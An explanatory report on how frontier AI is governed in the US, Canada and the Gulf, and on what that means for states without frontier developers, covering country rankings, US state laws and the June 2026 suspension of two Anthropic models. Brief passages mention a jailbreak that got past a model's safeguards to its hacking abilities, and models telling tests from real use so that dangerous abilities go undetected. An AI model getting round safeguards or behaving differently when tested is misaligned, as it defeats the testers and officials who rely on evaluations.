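# Regulatory competition among frontier AI countries in North America and the Gulf, and what it means for states without frontier models

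## What are frontier models, and why do national rules on them matter abroad?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft a contract, write software and check a doctor's notes, whereas older AI systems did one job each. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, both American, are well-known examples. Very few countries have a company that can train a frontier model, but people use them almost everywhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the number of weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably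 below a tenth.

When a government writes rules for AI developers on its territory, the rules also affect people abroad who have no vote there. A ban or delay imposed in Washington can change which models a clinic in Nairobi is able to use the next day. Whether it does depends on how companies build and deliver those models.

### Training a model, then running it

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how software turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers gather and clean text, images and other data from across the internet, then begin pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, test the model, and repeat. They also teach it to refuse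 dangerous requests at this stage.

According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This computing capacity is called "compute". The term can mean the hardware or the number of calculations (operations) it performs, and some laws use the number of operations to decide which models they cover. The largest training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

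Running a trained model, a step called inference, requires chips to calculate an answer to each request from the model's weights. One answer takes little computing power, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot, and recent "reasoning" models need more because they work through long intermediate steps before they answer. A country could therefore obtain a frontier model for free and still lack the machines to serve it to its own population.

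The buildings that house those machines are now very large. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centres, projects that one site in Abu Dhabi will reach 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment in early 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. It would then hold the equivalent of about two million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. The first 200 megawatts alone would cost $7.6 billion. These figures are projections, since the site is still under construction and the plan is changing. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reported in September that the Emirates were replacing the single campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target.

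Few states can find that much money and electricity, and even those that can struggle to get the chips, because only a handful of firms can make them. Computing capacity is therefore spread unevenly. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of the AI chips available through public cloud services, which found that a small number of countries host most of the advanced capacity, while many others have only enough to run models, or have none.

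### Hosted access and open weights

Users reach a model in one of two ways, and for a foreign government the difference matters more than almost anything else about it.

With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Users type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The company can monitor traffic, fix the model for everyone at once, and refuse customers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own or rented hardware, adapt it to a local language, and keep sensitive data on the premises. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China release such models, as do Meta and, since August 2025, OpenAI.

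A government with authority over the company can switch off the first kind, as the US government did in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for all customers, including Americans. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and access was back. The models were unavailable for less than three weeks, but governments elsewhere noticed. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held that month, describes the main international reaction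 as alarm at an American "kill switch", with much less attention to whatever danger had prompted the order.

No such switch exists for weights that are already public. Platforms like Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept the file can keep running or sharing it. This permanence also makes open weights risky. Bengio and colleagues stress that users can strip safeguards from open models far more easily than from closed ones, and that a developer who later finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the fix.

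Open weights therefore give a state that fears being cut off some protection, but it is limited. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026, and a year is a long time in this field. Open weights also protect only states that have the chips to run them. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on rented foreign servers can lose access to those servers.

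### Where a state can act on a model

Chips are the earliest point at which governments can intervene, and governments favour it because chips are physical objects. In the now-standard account, from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), large clusters of chips are hard to hide, officials can count them, sellers can withhold them from particular buyers, and very few firms make up the supply chain. None of this is true of model weights or ideas. Governments usually regulate chips through export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that algorithms that need less compute, untracked chips, and other countries' own chip industries could make control over chips less effective. The 2024 paper also concedes that finding a data centre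 does not reveal which models run inside it.

At the next stage, training, the state where a developer works or trains its models can require it to report large runs, guard the weights against theft or respect limits on data. Pre-training is the easiest part to regulate this way because it uses so much compute and data at once. Much recent progress has come from post-training, which is harder to detect because it needs less compute and more labour.

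Before a model's release, testers can check it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A US executive order of June 2026 set up federal vetting for up to a month before public release, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that participation was voluntary. Other states take part in testing by invitation. Anthropic says it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It is now less certain how much such tests prove, because Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected.

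When a company decides whether to release a model, to whom and in what form, a government can delay the release, limit it to approved customers or forbid it. Once the weights are openly released, a ban can no longer keep the model out of circulation. A government can still restrict a hosted model after release because the company must process every request, and the June order worked by interrupting that service.

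The last point at which states can regulate AI is its use. Within its own territory, every state can license medical software, set duties for banks and schools, protect patients' data, exclude a product from public purchasing or block it outright. These powers apply to the products that remain available after earlier decisions made elsewhere.

### One hospital, three governments

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, and Kenya has no frontier AI developer. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool its clinicians use in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, software sends the notes through an API to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to look at a red signal before continuing but makes the final decision. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16%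 fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Still, fewer errors is a real benefit, and a clinic that had it would not want to lose it suddenly.

Suppose a hospital in such a country buys a similar tool, and the model runs in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. This example is hypothetical, since Korom and colleagues do not report where Penda's requests went, but the arrangement is ordinary. Microsoft sells access to models through its Azure cloud, and its "Global" option allows it to process a request in any Azure region that runs the model, although stored data stays in the region the customer chose. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* advertises a site that could serve people within a 2,000-mile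 radius, up to half the world's population.

The United States has the most say, because its export rules determine whether the chips can go to the Gulf and its law covers the developer that trains, tests and releases the model. The United Arab Emirates hosts the data center and supplies the land and power. It can inspect the site or shut it down under the territorial principle, the ordinary rule that a state has authority over what happens within its borders.

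Those two claims can overlap. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second rule, the nationality principle, under which a state may also regulate its own companies abroad. If an American firm operates the Emirati data centre, Washington has a legal claim over the data centre as well as the model. In the paper's dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. These figures are rough because they rest on public announcements up to 2024, and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value. A legal claim also doesn't amount to control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the state can enforce its demands.

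The hospital's own government has real powers, but only over how the tool is used. Its health ministry can approve or ban the tool, require that a clinician make the final decision, and set terms for patients' data. In Penda's case, the Kenyan health ministry, the national digital health agency and Nairobi County all approved the study. The ministry can refuse a model even if Washington allows it, but it cannot keep one that Washington has withdrawn. It also did not see the model's training or set its tests.

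The order to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, which was 12:21 a.m. in Nairobi, where Penda's clinics stay open all night. A clinic that depended on Fable 5 would have had no warning. It might have coped, because the order left Anthropic's other models running and Penda's engineers had built their tool so that another model could replace GPT-4o. But a replacement from another American company would be subject to the same government. An open-weight model would avoid this dependence, provided the clinic could get the chips to run it.

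More clinics will soon be in this position. In *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, Adegoke (2026) reported a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

### Regulatory competition, spillover and the governance gap

The effect on the hospital's country is a spillover, which is a benefit or harm that one state's decision causes in another state that had no say in it. Kenyan patients benefit if American testing, which Kenya did not pay for, catches a fault before release, but they are harmed if an American order shuts the model down.

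The states at the earlier points also watch each other. Regulatory competition means that states adjust their rules to attract or keep mobile firms, investment or influence. A Gulf state might offer quick permits to win a data centre, or a government might soften a testing rule for fear that developers will leave. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* likens developers that move to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. It warns of a race to the bottom, in which each state ends up with weaker rules than it would choose if others could not undercut it. The essay gives no example of an AI developer that has moved for this reason, and evidence is needed to establish whether any such race is under way.

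The governance gap is the difference between how much frontier AI affects a state and how much that state can influence or check it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes a wide gap even for rich economies such as Japan and Canada, whose plans depend on compute, weights and API access, none of which they control. This overstates their lack of control, since a country with its own data centres controls some compute and anyone can hold open weights. The same commentary argues that countries without frontier developers matter greatly for how AI affects people's lives. The gap is narrower for a state that owns chips, or has something the developers' governments want, than for one that only uses AI services hosted abroad, for example in its hospitals.

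## Which countries can build frontier models, and which only use them?

Only the United States and China have developers whose models compete for the top places on independent tests. Perhaps half a dozen other countries, including Canada and the United Arab Emirates, train clearly weaker general-purpose models, and nearly all the rest use models from abroad. The division into these groups is open to dispute, because at least six ways of measuring a country's strength in AI exist and they produce different results.

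The most direct measure is the capability of the country's best model, as scored on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. Analysts often express the gap between countries' scores as a time lag. If an American model reached a certain score in March and the best Canadian model reaches it in November, Canada is eight months behind. Training compute, which some laws use as a threshold, is a poor guide to quality. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used about 4 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The Chinese model came out four months later and scored only slightly lower with less than a hundredth of the compute. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference.

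The remaining measures reflect control and exposure more than skill. The location of data centres and the ownership of developers show which governments can claim authority over a model. The share of the population that uses AI roughly indicates how much a country would lose if the service stopped. In 2025 the UAE had the highest share in the world, although it had no developer near the frontier.

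### Microsoft's ranking in 2025

In late 2025 Microsoft ranked countries by how many months their best AI models were behind the leading model. CTech's *Chatbots Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude* reports that Microsoft's frontier index covered every country with a model among the world's top 200 and compared each country's best model with OpenAI's GPT-5, which then ranked first. Seven countries qualified. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), China was 5.3 months behind the United States, South Korea 5.9, France 7.0, the United Kingdom 7.7, Canada 7.8 and Israel 11.6. China's best model was DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, and Israel's was AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7. The UAE did not qualify, though Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* praised it for very high use of AI "even without frontier-level model development".

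The index made the field look more even than it was. A country could qualify with a single model well down a list of 200, and it then counted as much as a country with dozens of models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones.

Microsoft also had to assign each company to a country. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and Epoch lists its Gemini models under both countries. Microsoft probably credited Gemini to the United States alone, because it put Britain 7.7 months behind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to GPT-5 than that on Epoch's scores. Microsoft also has a stake in the results, since it sells American models through its cloud and has invested in the Emirates.

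### What has changed since

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is more useful for following change over time. It combines many benchmarks into one scale. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In the data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. The best model from outside the United States was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was released on 16 July and scored 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score on 5 March, so China was a little over four months behind. Every model ahead of Kimi K3 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best models Epoch had scored from Google, Meta and xAI, although the margins of error overlap.

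Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, found much the same in July. Six developers, four American and two Chinese (Moonshot and Z AI), had a model that scored above 50 on its Intelligence Index.

Whether China is catching up is harder to say. Epoch estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Kimi K3 therefore only matched the smallest earlier gap. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the case, but it had some basis, since Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. The size of the gap also depends on the Chinese model chosen. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight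 months behind, and Epoch's dates imply a similar gap.

Hacking skill shows the clearest sign of a narrowing gap. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found two recent Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute used 70 narrow tests for this comparison, and the lag was somewhat longer on extended exercises. CAISI's first estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain because its cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

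Public benchmarks may also understate how far the followers trail, because developers can tune a model for tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private test results and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. Part of that difference could come from the testing method, according to the essay, because private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can lower the scores. Open models have trailed closed ones by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's average of four months since January 2026 is within that range. So the American lead over China has probably shrunk, but by a few months at most, and it has shrunk before and grown again.

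For countries behind those two, the limited evidence points the other way. Mistral AI, France's leading developer, released Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored 135.3 on Epoch's index, about eight months after OpenAI reached that level. Medium 3.5 followed in April 2026 with 142.5, a score that OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier, in December 2024. By this count, the French gap doubled in a year. The true gap may be smaller, because the margin of error on the second score could bring it down to about 12 months and Epoch's September data don't include the newer Mistral Large 4, but nothing in these figures suggests that France is closing it.

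### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Canada

The best argument for moving a Gulf state up the list is K2 Horizon, a family of six models released on 3 September 2026. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, developed them. The largest model has 375 billion parameters (weights) and uses 23 billion of them at a time. MBZUAI (2026) presents the release as proof of Emirati leadership in "frontier-grade" systems. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the technical page for one version of the largest model, describes it as competitive with closed frontier models.

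IFM's own results support a more modest claim. IFM compares K2 Horizon with three closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which all score below their makers' best models on Epoch's index. K2 Horizon is still well behind them on hard science. It scored 8.6% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, while the closed models scored between 17% and 23%. It does better on office-style work with software tools, and it beat both OpenAI models on one banking test. Among open-weight models, it lost to China's GLM-5.2 on 14 of the 17 tests for which IFM gives both scores, but it matched or beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test they shared.

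Epoch's September data omit K2 Horizon but include those two neighbours, GLM-5.2 at 152.0 and Nemotron 3 Ultra at 143.1. If K2 Horizon belongs between them, it came out about 10 to 17 months after American models of similar ability, a lag roughly similar to that of Mistral's models. The estimate is rough because the two organisations use different tests.

Independent evidence supports this. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the model 31 points, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models. That makes it a good open model, but the median for open models is far below the frontier. Comparing it directly with the leading models is difficult because Artificial Analysis keeps changing its tests. The top model in Artificial Analysis's August update scored 63 on an earlier version of the index. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0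 on a later version, according to Raschka, a researcher who keeps a public gallery of model designs. Neither score is comparable with K2 Horizon's 31.

IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, so some of the people behind an Emirati model work under American or French law. MBZUAI's announcement does not mention where the training took place. But the Emirates own the institution, and K2 Horizon is a large advance on Falcon, the model series that first brought Abu Dhabi international attention. Falcon-180B, which the city's Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023, scored 111.7 on Epoch's index, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4, which came out six months earlier. The latest Falcon model on Epoch's list, a small one from 2024, scored 109.1.

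There is less evidence that Saudi Arabia can build frontier models. Its ALLaM models concentrate on Arabic, and no Saudi model appears in Microsoft's group of seven or on Epoch's list. Their absence doesn't mean they would score poorly, and the usual tests would miss much of what an Arabic model is for. Raschka notes that the Artificial Analysis index consists mainly of English text tasks. A ministry in Riyadh might reasonably prefer a weaker model that writes good Arabic, but that wouldn't make it a frontier model, and Saudi Arabia has no result on these indexes to support calling it one.

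Canada's claim depends heavily on Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses and governments. Canada's 7.8 months in Microsoft's index is presumably based on a Cohere model. Epoch's September list of well over a hundred models includes none from Cohere, so the latest of these scores for Canada is about a year old. In 2025 Canada and France were less than a month apart. If Cohere has kept pace with Mistral since then, Canada is now about a year or more behind, but that is a guess about Cohere based on Mistral's record. The Artificial Analysis talk listed France, South Korea and the UAE as notable contributors after the United States and China, and left Canada out.

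Mexico and Qatar have no model on any of these lists. Neither is a builder of frontier models by any of the measures here.

### Data centres and money

AI hardware is even more concentrated than the models. Microsoft's 2025 report put 86% of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States and China, with China at 31.9 gigawatts. The campus that the Emirates are planning with the United States would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to Combs in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. That is about a sixth of China's total, a large amount for a country of its size, but the Emirates are now dispersing the project and may not build all of it. Investment is concentrated too. Caixin Global puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion.

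A country can host large data centres without being able to build frontier models. OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi can run American models without adding to what Emirati researchers can train, because chips help local developers only if those developers can use them. K2 Horizon is better evidence of Emirati capability than the much larger OpenAI site because it is Emirati-owned.

### Heavy users that do not build

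Ranking countries by AI use gives a very different order from ranking them by models. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the UAE used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share in the world. Singapore was second with 63.4%. The United States was 21st with 31.3%, behind Qatar at 41.8% and Canada at 37.3%. Saudi Arabia's share was 26.2% in late 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Mexico was outside the top 30 at that time, so its share was at most 26.5%.

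Microsoft derives these figures from anonymised data on the use of its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. The method counts a person who asked one question the same as a programmer who worked with AI all day. It also measures shares, not totals, and the United States has far more users than the UAE. But a gap of almost 40 percentage points is too wide for the method alone to explain. Microsoft attributes it to the UAE's early preparation, including a minister for AI from 2017 and AI in public services years before ChatGPT, and to people's trust in the technology there. In a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, against 32% in the United States.

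South Korea has capable AI developers of its own, but even there the growth in use owed a lot to an American company. The number of users grew by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes this partly to government policy, partly to a craze for AI-made pictures, and partly to OpenAI's models getting better at Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5 scored the full 100.

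AI use is rising more slowly in poorer countries, so the gap is widening. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose from 22.9% to 27.5% in the Global North and from 13.1% to 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft attributes the slower growth to unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and a lack of digital skills, none of which a better model would fix.

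### Sorting the countries

The table sorts countries into four classes, and a country can belong to more than one. Frontier developers have a model within about eight months of the leader on 2026 tests. Near-frontier developers train general-purpose models good enough for the international rankings, but the newest evidence puts them about a year or more behind the leader, or they have no recent score on these indexes. Compute hosts have large AI data centres or are building them. Adopters use AI but have no developer or large host site of their own.

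| Country | Class | Best evidence on its models | Working-age users, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier developer, compute host | Every leading model since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 31.3% |
| China | Frontier developer, compute host | Four to eight months behind, depending on the model | Outside the top 25 |
| France | Near-frontier developer | 7.0 months behind in 2025; about 16 in April 2026 | 47.8% |
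| South Korea | Near-frontier developer | 5.9 months behind in 2025 | 37.1% |
| United Kingdom | Near-frontier developer | 7.7 months behind in 2025, apparently without Google DeepMind | 42.2% |
| Canada | Near-frontier developer | 7.8 months behind in 2025 | 37.3% |
| Israel | Near-frontier developer | 11.6 months behind in 2025 | 38.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | Near-frontier developer, compute host | K2 Horizon, perhaps 10 to 17 months behind | 70.1% |
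| Saudi Arabia | Compute host, on the strength of its plans | No score on these indexes | 26.2% (late 2025) |
| Qatar | Adopter | No score on these indexes | 41.8% |
| Mexico | Adopter | No score on these indexes | 26.5% or lower (late 2025) |

Britain's place is the easiest to dispute. The United Kingdom moves into the first class if Google DeepMind counts as British because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but stays where it is if ownership decides. Both location and ownership matter to regulators, since the British government can make demands of the laboratory and the US government can make demands of its parent company.

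China is at the frontier only if we count models a few months behind the best one. No Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index. A government that wants the most capable model has to deal with American companies, but China is a real alternative for a government that would accept one a few months behind.

Before September 2026, the Emirates would have ranked as a host and an adopter, and K2 Horizon is the only reason to rank them higher. If a model a year behind the frontier does not count as near it, the Emirates drop out of the second class, and so do France and probably Canada. North America would then have one frontier-model country and the Gulf would have none.

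## How do the United States and Canada govern frontier models?

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, but three states have passed their own. President Trump has issued an executive order and signed a voluntary accord with six companies, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to take two models off the market. Canada has done less. Its one attempt at an AI law died in Parliament in January 2025, and the federal government has since relied mainly on research, spending and voluntary commitments.

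### What the states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws written for frontier models, and they share much of their wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws, which all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it protects the weights from theft and how it decides on release. With each new model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the company's risk assessments. It must also report serious safety incidents to state officials.

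California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Forum compared the texts in June, but by July lawyers and congressional staff were counting it as a state law.

None of the three requires approval before release, so a company that publishes its documents and reports its incidents on time can release any model it likes. The documents can also lack detail. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) points to xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company write a better one.

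Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to give developers the least trouble, and the Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules that would stop them. He attributes the problem to a state government's limited capacity to supervise technical audits of companies based elsewhere, rather than to the act's drafting.

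The threshold of 10^26 operations creates another gap. A developer that gets close to the frontier with far less compute, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, has no obligations under these definitions, wherever it is based.

The White House has tried to discourage such laws but cannot repeal them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that only Congress can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

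States have sometimes retreated anyway. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican legislator's frontier bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that federal pressure decided either case. Colorado's act also dealt more with automated decisions about people, such as hiring, than with frontier models. The three frontier laws still stand.

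### The June order and the August framework

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly dismissed talk of national security risks from AI. That changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It was nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

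The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to create classified tests of models' hacking ability, with the director of the National Security Agency in a leading role, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. The results determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. "Trusted partners" get access next, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before the model's public release.

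The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

No developer has to take part. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Skadden still advised developers to consider the 30 days when planning release dates. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary scheme could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

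The detailed rules are secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration was still refusing. The tests have to be partly secret because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. That doesn't explain hiding the procedure, such as who qualifies as a trusted partner or how a company can contest a result.

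### How two Anthropic models disappeared for 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable belongs to the same class as Mythos, but its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. Amazon then apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. Officials believed the jailbreak could give ordinary users access to Fable's hacking capabilities.

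Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department issued its order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco. It is less clear whether a foreigner who only queries a hosted model has received an export, and Bullock calls the order's legal basis potentially questionable.

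An AI company doesn't normally know its users' citizenship, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. Transformer argues that the government expected this and wanted Americans to lose access too. The official's remark about a failed request to pause the release supports that reading, although it comes from a single anonymous source. The department lifted the controls on 1 July.

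OpenAI had a different experience two weeks after the order. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave a preview to a small group of trusted partners instead and told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials towards a general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead. The delay lasted 12 days, although nobody had formally ordered it.

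### The case for calling it licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The executive branch now influences what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. What happened to Anthropic gives other companies a reason not to refuse the government's requests. Transformer reached the same conclusion about licensing in June, and Bullock writes that commentators across the political spectrum agree.

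In its defence, the administration mostly cites its own order, which rules out a licence requirement and describes a voluntary programme. The official also told Axios that Fable was an emergency and the restriction was temporary. Both points have some merit. A licence normally requires everyone in a trade to ask before acting, but Commerce acted against one company after its product was on sale, and it withdrew the restriction within three weeks. OpenAI accepted a request that it was legally free to refuse.

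Even so, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July 2026. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for approval before going further. It is much harder to establish whether the practice became routine. Two episodes, both involving models with strong hacking skills, don't show how the government treats every release, and the framework that might clarify this is unpublished.

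Most of these critics accept a role for government. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need official oversight, and Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. They object to the procedure, because the government acted without a published standard and gave the company no hearing.

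The government's dispute with Anthropic makes this worse. Since February the Defense Department has been trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders can't tell how much the June order was about the jailbreak and how much about the company. The Center also raises the possibility that officials could give one political party early access and deny it to the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list of trusted partners would make it hard to detect.

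### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would replace much of this improvisation. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a text for comment before any formal introduction.

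The draft's 45 sections range from school lessons to cybersecurity, but the part on frontier models closely follows the state laws. Bullock found passages copied almost word for word from California's. The draft differs mainly in supervision. It would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year and make it close to a regulator. CAISI would license auditors and set rules on their conflicts of interest, and it could order an extra audit after an accident.

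| Law or draft | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Yes, by an auditor the developer chooses | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | $1 million per violation per day |

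Bullock sees a gap in the draft's audit rules. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for hiding records, but the draft doesn't clearly require the developer to fix the problems the auditor finds.

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens after a model is deployed and enforce general laws, such as those on fraud. The proposal is much narrower than the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

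Development and deployment overlap. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to children would probably survive, but one that requires a company to train the chatbot differently might not. Bullock would accept federal frontier rules that replaced only the three state frontier laws, but he thinks a court would read the draft more broadly than that. He calls it the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

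Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and says the bill was introduced on 23 July.

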